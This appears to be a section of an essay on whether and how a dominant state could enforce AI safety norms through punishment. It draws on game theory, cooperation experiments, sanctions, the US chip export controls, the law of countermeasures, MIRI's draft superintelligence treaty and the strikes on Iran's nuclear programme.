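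In *Punish or perish?* (2007), a review of research on human cooperation, the mathematician Karl Sigmund explains why punishment is hard to establish and sustain. In a group of 100 players, for example, each punishment might take a fee of 1 from the punisher and a fine of 3 from the target. A lone punisher among 99 players who break the norm pays 99 in fees, while each of the others loses only 3, so punishing can't spread. If the other 99 players are all punishers, a lone player who breaks the norm loses 297 and each punisher pays 1, so breaking the norm can't spread either. But players who keep the norm and never punish avoid even that fee, and they can spread until too few punishers remain to deter anyone.

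In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy he called a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In his model, a player who breaks a norm gains 3 points, and each of the other nineteen players loses 1. Anyone who sees the breach can punish it, which takes 9 points from the target and 2 from the punisher. When players could punish only breaches, the norm tended to collapse, because they did better by letting others punish. Axelrod then let players punish anyone they saw ignoring a breach, with the same losses for each side. Ignoring a breach saves 2 points but risks losing 9, so players do better to punish once the chance of being punished for inaction exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. In his simulations, adding the metanorm was usually enough to establish the norm if players were fairly ready to punish from the start.

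One objection to metanorms is that if people who ignore breaches must be punished, someone must also punish those who fail to punish them, and so on without end. Sigmund adds that experiments had not found people punishing at these higher levels. *The evolution of metanorms*, a replication, generally supported Axelrod's results. But when groups differed in power, metanorms failed unless the model included a more elaborate system of sanctions. This seriously limits how well the results apply to a dominant actor, which is by definition more powerful than the rest.

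The United States already uses something like a metanorm in its secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign banks and companies for dealing with a party it has sanctioned. The threat works because most large banks need access to dollars. Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States if it decides not to enforce a norm.

A dominant actor will punish alone if its own share of the benefit is larger than the whole cost of punishing. In the example, that means suffering more than 16/30, or 53%, of the harm from breaches. The economist Mancur Olson argued more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a member with a large enough stake will provide a shared benefit by itself, and the smaller members will let it. A state with most of the leading developers, and the companies that depend on their models, might well have such a stake in a safety norm.

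A state will probably refuse to punish a violation if most of the harm falls on other countries, if the target is an important trading partner, or if it wants its own developers to be free to do the same. It may also refuse as a bargaining tactic. If it expects its allies to contribute, it gains by appearing reluctant, and they gain by appearing not to care. A norm can then go unenforced even though every state involved would rather contribute its share than see the norm collapse.

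Keeping a norm and enforcing it are also less closely connected than these models assume. The first study in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* found that people inclined to contribute little to a shared fund punished low contributors about as much as cooperative people did. If developers are similar, a company that would cut corners given the chance may still support penalties for others that do so. This would increase the number of potential punishers, although a target might reasonably accuse some of them of hypocrisy.

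### Punishment in the laboratory

In 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on costly punishment. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Every token in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group gains 0.6. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can spend one token to deduct three from another player.

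Fehr and Gächter had 240 students play six rounds without punishment and six with it, changing the groups every round so that no one met the same player twice. Sigmund reports that contributions fell over time when players couldn't punish and rose quickly when they could. Players paid to punish even though only strangers would benefit if the punished player then behaved better. This suggests that actors may be willing to enforce a norm at a loss to themselves.

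But the players' average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment. Each token spent on punishing destroys four tokens in all, while each extra token in the pool creates only 0.6. To break even, a token spent on punishing therefore has to bring in nearly seven extra tokens of contributions. Income should recover once everyone cooperates and the threat of punishment is enough to keep them cooperating, but six rounds leave little time for that to happen.

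In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) studied punishment between two people who meet repeatedly. Their 104 participants played prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 units in two of the sessions, and 3 units in the other two. Defecting meant taking 1 unit from the other player. In one session of each pair, players could also punish, paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

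| Benefit of cooperation | Moves that were cooperative, no punishment | Moves that were cooperative, with punishment | Moves that were punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Cooperation rose, but average earnings did not change significantly, because punishing used up the gains from the extra cooperation. In the session with the smaller benefit, the five highest earners never punished anyone. The lowest earners tended to punish the most. High earners typically responded to defection by defecting themselves, which sometimes restored cooperation. Punishment typically did not restore it, and sometimes led to a string of punishments in return.

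Dreber and colleagues checked whether punishers earned less only because they had met worse partners. They found that players who were more likely to punish after a defection earned less, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. However, the players chose whether to punish, so those who did may have differed in other ways that lowered their earnings.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that this result merely reflects the design. With only two players, a player can retaliate against a defector by defecting, so a separate punishment is unnecessary. In a larger group, defecting hurts everyone, including those who cooperated, and punishment is useful because it can single out the offender. This is a good objection, especially since AI development involves more than two actors. But the paper goes too far in claiming that, by definition, punishment could not have raised earnings. Punishing left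 a player 2 worse off than defecting in that round. Restoring cooperation was worth 1 a round in the sessions with the smaller benefit and 2 in the others, and on average three more rounds followed. Punishing would therefore have raised earnings if it had increased the chance of restoring cooperation by more than two-thirds in the first case or one-third in the second, but apparently it didn't.

The length of the game also matters. Later in 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton published an experiment with the shared pool in which some groups played 50 rounds instead of 10. In the longer games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, because they seldom had to punish once cooperation was established. On this evidence, punishing seems to bring early losses that the punisher recovers only if it lasts long enough. An AI race that ends in two years may not leave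 enough time.

Dreber's players were equally strong, whereas a dominant actor is stronger than its target. Bone, Wallace and colleagues matched strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (2015). Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit. In some circumstances, punishment made the punished player more likely both to defect and to retaliate. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that strength makes punishment effective, at least between two players with nobody watching.

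The target may also take revenge on those who kept the norm. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. In every city, some players punished others for contributing as much as they had, or more. In some cities, players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities. The last column gives the effect of the change in contributions alone on average income per round.

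| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Effect on income before the cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +5.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +5.5 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +4.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

In Boston, the gain would have disappeared if each player had spent an average of 1.3 tokens a round on punishing. There was no gain in Athens or Muscat. In five of the 16 cities, punishment did not significantly raise contributions, and people contributed less in cities where they punished cooperators more.

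Revenge seems to be part of the explanation. Players who were punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next, although they weren't told who had punished them. A developer that loses its chip licences would know who took them away, which could make revenge easier. Herrmann and colleagues also found that people punished cooperators more in countries with a weaker rule of law and a greater tolerance of tax evasion and similar conduct. They conclude that informal punishment works better alongside trusted courts and police than as a substitute for them. Rival states have little access to trusted courts or police to settle their disputes, so enforcement between them may resemble the results in Athens more than those in Boston. This is only an analogy, since the players were undergraduates with a few tokens at stake.

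In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, each generation of players passed advice to the next. Players punished often when it was free. When it cost one cent, punishment in one series fell to zero by the fourth generation but later recovered, which suggests that advice can sustain punishment despite its cost. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* argues that we should not expect people who punish to win to raise contributions, unlike those who punish because they think someone acted unfairly. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* found that punishment helped enforce bad norms in groups where contributing was inefficient. An actor may therefore bear the full burden of punishing to uphold a rule that leaves everyone worse off.

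### What economic sanctions cost

Sanctions have much higher stakes than laboratory games, but their results are harder to interpret. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, who compiled the best-known record of sanctions in the twentieth century, judged about a third of them at least partly successful. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of these successes and accepted only five, mainly because he thought that in many of the others force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded.

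Hufbauer and colleagues also estimated that sanctions reduced American exports by $15 billion to $19 billion in 1995. A punisher's own measures can cause much of its loss. Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz studied the trade that Western countries lost with Russia after 2014 and found that most of it was in products that Russia had not banned in retaliation. Banks and insurers had become wary of dealing with Russia, so the sanctions affected far more trade than Western countries had meant to restrict.

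Success also depends on whether the target is a rival. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that rivals who expect further conflict concede less, because a concession would strengthen an opponent they will face again and might invite more demands. In an invented example, conceding would transfer 3 units from the target to the sender, while sanctions would take 5 from the target and 2 from the sender. A friendly target would concede, because it would lose 3 instead of 5. A rival might count each unit the sender gains as half a unit lost to itself, and each unit the sender loses as half a unit gained. It would then lose 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 by conceding and 5 − 1 = 4 by holding out, so it would hold out.

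The same attitude makes the sender more willing to impose sanctions. It loses 2 when it sanctions a friend, but has a net gain of 0.5 when it sanctions a rival whose losses it counts as gains of half the size. So a sender is most willing to punish the targets that are least likely to give in. For a dominant AI state, penalizing an ally's developer may therefore achieve more than imposing the same penalty on a rival's, even though punishing the rival's would be much more popular at home.

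### The American chip controls

American controls on chip exports to China provide the best available evidence of what such a penalty costs. The United States adopted them to limit China's military and technological capabilities, not to enforce a shared safety norm, and China had not broken any agreed rule about AI safety. We can therefore learn about costs from them, but not about whether punishing breaches deters others.

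Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier export controls, but in April 2025 the American government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It also reported being unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20 chips, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. The write-off and the lost sales cover some of the same chips, so they can't be added together. The lost sales alone came to about $10.5 billion, against total sales of about $91 billion in the two quarters.

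Nvidia could afford this loss, which may be why the government was willing to impose it. The same loss would have ruined a smaller company. Shareholders and suppliers also bore the loss, but the officials who imposed it did not.

The government changed its mind that summer and agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He was lobbying against the controls, so he had an interest in exaggerating the damage. But the episode shows that lifting a penalty may not bring the lost trade back, and that the target can influence when a penalty ends.

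China's retaliation in 2025 was more painful. China processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and many electronic devices. In April it began to require licences for exports of seven of them, and within weeks Ford had to close a plant in Chicago for lack of magnets. China was responding to American tariffs rather than chip controls, so this damage should not be counted as a cost of the chip controls.

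A second round in October was more closely connected. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced licensing for more rare earths and for some foreign-made products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. It said it would review exports for advanced chips case by case. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and President Xi met on 30 October and agreed to a truce in which each side suspended its new rules for a year, but China's April licensing rules remained in place.

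The United States gave up a control, at least temporarily, because of what China could withhold. This kind of loss is easy to miss in trade figures. The target may learn from a penalty how much leverage it has, which makes every later penalty more damaging to the punisher.

The evidence on substitution is mixed. The controls gave Chinese chip makers a large home market with less foreign competition, and in September 2025 Huawei announced a three-year plan for new AI chips. Chinese companies that would once have bought from Nvidia now had to help make domestic chips usable, if only by writing software for them. Huang and other critics of the controls argued that this would create the competitor the United States feared.

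Supply was the main obstacle to replacing American chips with Chinese ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Separate controls on chip-making machinery helped keep that number down. The Financial Times reported in August that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. China had been seeking independence in chips for years before the controls, so the controls can't explain all of the substitution that followed. They probably increased demand for Chinese chips while delaying the supply. If so, the punisher gains leverage for a few years but may then lose it permanently, which is a bad trade unless it mainly needs the leverage in those years.

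### Making punishment cheaper

A coalition can share the cost of punishing. In the example at the start of this section, the state lost 1 by punishing and its allies gained 15, so a contribution of 2 from the allies would leave both the state and its allies better off than if nobody punished. Allies can also make it harder for the target to buy substitutes. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chip-making machinery, which made it much harder for China to replace the American equipment it could no longer buy. But each member of a coalition still gains by quietly letting its own companies sell while the others hold back, so members have to monitor one another. The coalition also can't act more firmly than its most reluctant essential member allows.

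Compensating those at home who lose money from a punishment can make the threat more credible by weakening domestic opposition, though it does not reduce the total cost. When the Carter administration imposed the 1980 grain embargo, it bought up grain contracts and raised support for farmers. A government that intends to cut off a rival's chips could similarly promise to buy the unsold chips for its own researchers. The promise should cover a limited period, or companies will have no reason to look for other customers.

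A government pays for rewards when developers comply and for punishments when they don't. Suppose there are ten developers, each reward costs 1 and each punishment costs 5. If nine comply, rewards cost 9 and punishments cost 5. If only six comply, rewards cost 6 and punishments cost 20. So if both persuade the same number of developers, threats are cheaper when nearly all comply and rewards are cheaper when many don't. Some developers may also threaten a breach just to collect a reward.

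Withholding help from a violator costs the punisher less than punishing it directly. Sigmund describes an experiment in which people alternated between contributing to a shared pool and rounds in which they could give money to one another. They could refuse to give to someone who had contributed nothing, which saved them money. They still punished directly, but less often and with better-chosen targets, and contributions rose more than with punishment alone. Laboratories that share security findings or testing tools could similarly exclude a member that breaks the norm. Exclusion works only against a developer that needs what the others share, and withholding safety research may make that developer's next model more dangerous.

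## How punishment escalates and what limits it

A punisher that begins with a small penalty may find it hard to stop there, because if the target ignores the penalty or retaliates, the punisher must either do more or visibly back down. In 2008 Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation defined escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. A state can therefore escalate without realising it. For example, a government may think that secretly slowing a rival's data centre is milder than sanctions because it hurts fewer people, while the rival sees it as an attack on its territory.

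Sometimes the punisher plans an escalation ladder, a series of responses ordered from mild to severe, and moves up only if the target keeps breaking the norm. The strategist Herman Kahn published one in 1965 with 44 rungs, ending in all-out nuclear war. A ladder lets the target give in at each rung, but it also gives the punisher an obvious next step whenever a response fails.

Conflicts also escalate when the target believes that it kept the norm or that the penalty was far too harsh. It then sees its own retaliation as fair punishment, while the original punisher sees it as a second breach. Each side can keep raising its penalties while believing that it is only responding, as the United States and China did for part of 2025.

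Punishment can also escalate without anyone intending it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, spread to tens of thousands of computers in other countries but did little harm there. A similar attack on an AI data centre might shut down hospitals that rely on the same machines, and their government would be under pressure to respond.

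### Threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling saw that a state could use the risk of accidents to threaten an opponent. It can't credibly threaten to start a disastrous war over a modest dispute, because the war would hurt it too much. But it can take a step, such as sending warships into contested waters, that might lead to war through events neither side fully controls. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

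Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and the punisher would gain 5 by getting its way. The punisher would never start the war on purpose, but it might take a step with a 4% chance of leading to war, because its expected loss is only 4. The target faces the same expected loss from another such step, so if it would lose only 3 by giving way, it does better to give way.

If the target would lose 6 by giving way, it does better to endure one more step, and perhaps another. After ten steps, the chance that war has broken out is about one in three, although neither side wanted it. Proposals for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects rely partly on this kind of risk. A punisher might reasonably accept a 4% risk of war to stop a project with a 10% chance of causing something worse, but not to enforce a deadline for safety reports.

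### Punishing the innocent

Mistakes about who committed a breach make escalation more likely, because an innocent target has good reason to feel wronged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers breach a norm, and inspectors detect 90% of the breaches but also wrongly flag 5% of the developers that kept the norm. The inspectors would flag 90 guilty developers and 45 innocent ones, so a third of those flagged would be innocent.

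| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 developers that breach | 90 | 10 |
| 900 developers that keep the norm | 45 | 855 |

Of the 135 flagged developers, 45, or one in three, are innocent. This share rises as more developers follow the norm. If only 1% breach it, the inspectors flag 9 guilty developers and about 50 innocent ones, so about 85% of those flagged are innocent.

A second check greatly reduces false accusations. If inspectors re-examine the 135 flagged developers with the same accuracy, they flag 81 guilty developers again and only about 2 innocent ones. This works only if the two checks are prone to different errors. A second analyst who looks at the same ambiguous satellite picture will probably make the same mistake as the first.

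Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence in the same way as penalties aimed at rivals that have kept the norm. With the figures above, a breach raises the chance of a penalty from 5% to 90%. If the breach is worth 1, deterring it requires a penalty F such that 0.85F > 1, which means F must exceed about 1.2.

Wrongful penalties may also discourage developers from joining a regime. Suppose membership is worth 0.5 to a developer after the cost of the required safety work. If inspectors wrongly flag 5% of honest members, a penalty of F reduces an honest member's expected payoff by 0.05F, so the developer gains by joining only if F is below 10. Any penalty between 1.2 and 10 then deters breaches and keeps membership worthwhile. But if inspectors catch only 50% of breaches and wrongly flag 20% of honest members, the penalty must exceed 3.3 to deter breaches and stay below 2.5 to attract members. No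 penalty can do both, though more accurate inspection could make it possible.

This calculation assumes that a developer gains nothing by staying out, which is often wrong. An outsider may skip the safety work, gain the same 1 as a member that breaches, and face no penalty. Membership must then be worth more than 1 + 0.05F to attract developers, so a regime whose membership is worth 0.5 attracts nobody, whatever its penalties. Its founders have to make membership worth more or reduce what outsiders can gain, for instance by denying them chips.

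### How one mistake becomes a feud

Strict reciprocity can turn a single error into a long series of penalties. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and A breaches once by accident. B breaches in the next round, A breaches in the round after that, and they keep alternating. In every round one of them gets 2 and the other gets −1, so each averages 0.5 instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated.

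The feud ends only with another mistake, which is as likely to leave both sides breaching in every round as to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare but never stop, two such players average 0.5 in the long run, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin.

Forgiving some breaches solves most of this problem. If each side ignores a breach one time in three, a feud lasts for two acts of retaliation on average. A rival that always breached would go unpunished a third of the time and average 0.67 per round, less than the 1 it would get by keeping the norm. Each side has to forgive less than half the time, because a rival forgiven half the time would do as well by always breaching as by keeping the norm.

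Contrition also limits escalation. In 1995 Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found that cooperation recovered quickly if a player that had breached by mistake accepted one act of retaliation without responding. But this works only if the player knows that it made the mistake. If B wrongly believes that A breached, A has nothing to be contrite about, and only forgiveness or better information will end the feud. A hotline between laboratories or governments might therefore prevent more escalation than a carefully chosen penalty.

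### Starting with small penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that most of the lasting ones used graduated sanctions, which start small and grow if the offender repeats the breach or commits a serious one. A small first penalty shows the offender that somebody noticed the breach, and does limited damage if it was a mistake or a response to an emergency.

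Graduated penalties can protect innocent developers while weakening deterrence only slightly. Suppose a developer makes ten releases, and inspectors are as accurate as in the table above. One regime imposes a penalty of 2 every time it flags a developer. Another imposes 0.25 the first time and 2 after that.

| Expected loss over ten releases | Penalty of 2 each time | 0.25 first, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
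| Developer that always keeps the norm | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Developer that always breaches | 18 | 16.25 |

A developer that always breaches gains 10 from its breaches, so both regimes deter it, but graduated penalties cut the honest developer's loss by 70%. The benefit would shrink if errors were not random. Inspectors who misunderstood one laboratory's unusual methods would flag it repeatedly and impose increasingly severe penalties, even though it had done nothing wrong.

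Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's principles. But the people in these communities mostly knew one another and expected to share the resource for decades. A herder who grazes one extra cow does limited harm and will be back next year. Graduated penalties suit AI breaches that resemble the herder's, such as late reports or skipped tests. They do almost nothing to deter a developer that plans to breach only once, at the decisive moment, because the first penalty is the smallest.

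### What the law of countermeasures allows

States have rules for punishing one another, though few people would call them rules for punishment. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. Articles 49 to 54 cover countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that are allowed in response to another state's illegal act. For example, a state might suspend a trade treaty with a country that has broken an arms-control treaty. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

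Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must normally call on the other state to comply, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may act urgently to preserve its rights. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state must end them once the other state has complied, and suspend them if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions.

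These rules address each of the routes to escalation described earlier. Notice gives an accused state time to correct a mistake, proportionality limits retaliation, and reversibility makes an error easier to repair. In 1978, after France refused to let a Pan Am flight's passengers disembark in Paris, the United States prepared to stop Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitration before the ban took effect. The tribunal accepted the American measure as proportionate, but it warned that countermeasures can escalate a dispute and urged great moderation.

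International law is poorly suited to punishment intended mainly as an example to others. A state may take countermeasures only to make the offender comply, and must end them once the offender has complied. If the supposed offender turns out not to have acted illegally, the state that took countermeasures has itself broken the law.

Most AI safety norms are not law, so breaking them doesn't entitle anyone to take countermeasures. A state can still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but legal acts such as refusing visas or ending voluntary aid. Many export controls may count as retorsion, depending on the trade agreements between the two countries.

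It is also unclear who may respond when a breach endangers everyone but has not yet injured any particular state. Article 54 leaves open whether states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures. In 2019 Estonia said that they could in response to cyber operations, while France said that they could not. Letting every state respond would reduce free riding on enforcement, but it would also let several states impose penalties that are each proportionate but excessive in total.

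### A treaty that ends in force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

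The United States and China would lead the regime through an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The draft sets out four kinds of response.

| Response | What it involves | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Acknowledgement within 36 hours and clarification within 5 days | Any member state |
| Challenge inspection | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each member country | The Council, by consensus |
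| Finding of a violation | More monitoring, surrender of hardware or a call for sanctions | The Council, by consensus |
| Protective action | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on hardware | Any member state, with a later review by the Council |

A state could take protective action if it had credible evidence that someone was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the state would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action.

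The draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which makes punishment easier to trigger. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that secretly trained a similar model for ordinary commercial use could therefore expose its country to a military strike. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and setting them too high could be fatal.

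The voting rules create a more serious problem. The Council acts by consensus, with no exception for a member accused of a violation, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Both countries would run their own intelligence efforts, which might expose a violation even without an inspection. But a state with strong evidence and no access to the site would be left with diplomacy, sanctions or force, and the draft explicitly authorises it to use force on its own.

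A 24-hour inspection is still useful as a second check before anyone escalates further. Officials could watch the site during those hours and search people and vehicles leaving it. A developer couldn't easily move thousands of chips in a day without someone noticing, although it could delete files or send a model elsewhere over a network.

A state whose data centre has just been bombed is unlikely to feel bound by the promise not to retaliate, and it could deny that the action was measured. Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides, so it is better to state openly when they may do so and to set limits. This is a reasonable argument for written limits, but a written right to strike might also give a state an excuse it would otherwise lack. The draft bases the right on self-defence, which the UN Charter allows if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers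 doubt that self-defence covers a threat not yet materialised, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

States outside the agreement would face the same penalties without having consented to them. In a separate post, MIRI's team argues that one reckless project anywhere could undo every member's caution. Under its proposal, the coalition would offer members access to its computing clusters, and smaller members technical and financial help. Non-members would lose access to chips, and members could ban imports of their AI services. If a non-member moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would proceed from sanctions to cyber interdiction and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies in a few countries, so the coalition might never need to go beyond the early steps. That seems plausible for a small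 state that starts with few chips, but much less plausible for China or the United States.

Scher and colleagues propose that a member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face protective action afterwards. They point to North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their rule would make a similar exit much harder, but it would also give a state that wanted to leave a strong reason to cheat in secret, since it would lose its chips if it announced its withdrawal.

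Some proposed alternatives rely on denial. Each superpower could install kill switches in the other's computing clusters, or chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Withholding permission does less damage than a missile, and the countries can restore it after a mistake, whereas a permanent kill switch can't be reversed.

The regime would become harder to enforce without mistakes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms too. If some of that research continued anyway, inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller clusters, most of them used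 for permitted work.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and open some paths to authoritarian control. They think racing is worse, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the plan. The case for striking suspected AI projects depends heavily on the probability of disaster. Suppose a strike has a 4% chance of starting a war, a disaster caused by AI would be ten times as bad as the war, and two in three suspected projects are real. If each real project has a 10% chance of causing the disaster, a strike prevents about 17 times as much expected harm as it causes. If the chance is 0.1%, it causes six times as much expected harm as it prevents. Both figures assume that the strike ends the project.

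### Accept, negotiate or coerce

A state with good evidence that a rival will deploy a dangerous AI system within, say, two years could use force, but it could also accept the deployment, negotiate limits in advance, or threaten to stop it.

Acceptance avoids a conflict but lets the rival decide how careful to be. Powerful states rarely like this option but have taken it before. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons in the 1940s or hydrogen bombs in the 1950s.

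An agreement could forbid deployment until the developer had shown that the system was safe, and could also limit how the system was used. The safety requirement should be easier to negotiate, since no government wants a system it can't control. Limits on use are harder to agree on, because research in physics might produce cheap energy or a new weapon. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was complying, such as access to training data or a lock that required both states' consent before a large run. Two years is a short time to negotiate all this, given that states spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

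Coercion doesn't require the target's consent, but sanctions and sabotage often only delay a determined state. When they fail, the coercing state must choose between harsher measures and a humiliating retreat. It may also have misjudged the threat, as the United States did in the late 1950s when it greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

An agreement therefore looks like the least bad choice, but it can't entirely replace coercion. A rival close to success may negotiate only to gain time, and an agreement without penalties relies on trust. A threat without an offer is also weak, because the target doesn't know what would end the pressure.

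### What happened in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has faced nearly every step of escalation, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for protective action. The UN first imposed sanctions in 2006. Iran's economy suffered, but the country kept installing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about a thousand of them around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

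A negotiated deal in 2015 did much more to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Iran agreed to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The sanctions helped produce the deal, since they gave other countries something to trade. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and brought American sanctions back, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026).

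Force can quickly follow a formal finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Iranian news site Tabnak's text of the agency's latest report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), gives the sequence of events in Iran. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July. It agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, then declared that agreement void in November.

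The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran reached a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). The deal soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)). Iran tried to close the strait to ships that would not follow its rules, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

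The strikes are thought to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*), so the delay is already well over a year.

The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium survived the attacks, but inspectors, who would normally verify such material every month, no longer know where it is. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), Iran told the agency in February that normal inspections were "legally untenable" after the attacks. By November the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from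 peaceful uses, and its board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

Force therefore delayed Iran's nuclear programme but left outsiders knowing less about it. This also weakens deterrence, because Iran now has a better chance of hiding a weapons project. Ray Takeyh, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, expects repeated strikes to delay Iran's ambitions without ending them, and thinks the government may become more determined to hide its work. Iran had enough material for several weapons before the attack and had not yet made one, though nobody can rule out the argument from defenders of the strikes that it might have built a bomb by now if nobody had attacked.

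The United States has since de-escalated, at least in part. In early December Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump saw no need for major military action because the blockade and sanctions were working (World Israel News' *Rubio* (2026)). The American government had sanctioned more than 250 people and organisations since August, and Iranian inflation was about 86%. This shows that the measures hurt Iran, but Iran still says it won't let inspectors return until the American military threat is lifted (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)).

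A target has little reason to comply if it expects punishment either way, and a punisher that strikes during talks makes its next offer harder to believe. On 4 December, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran had been attacked three times during negotiations, though he remained open to new talks (Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*).

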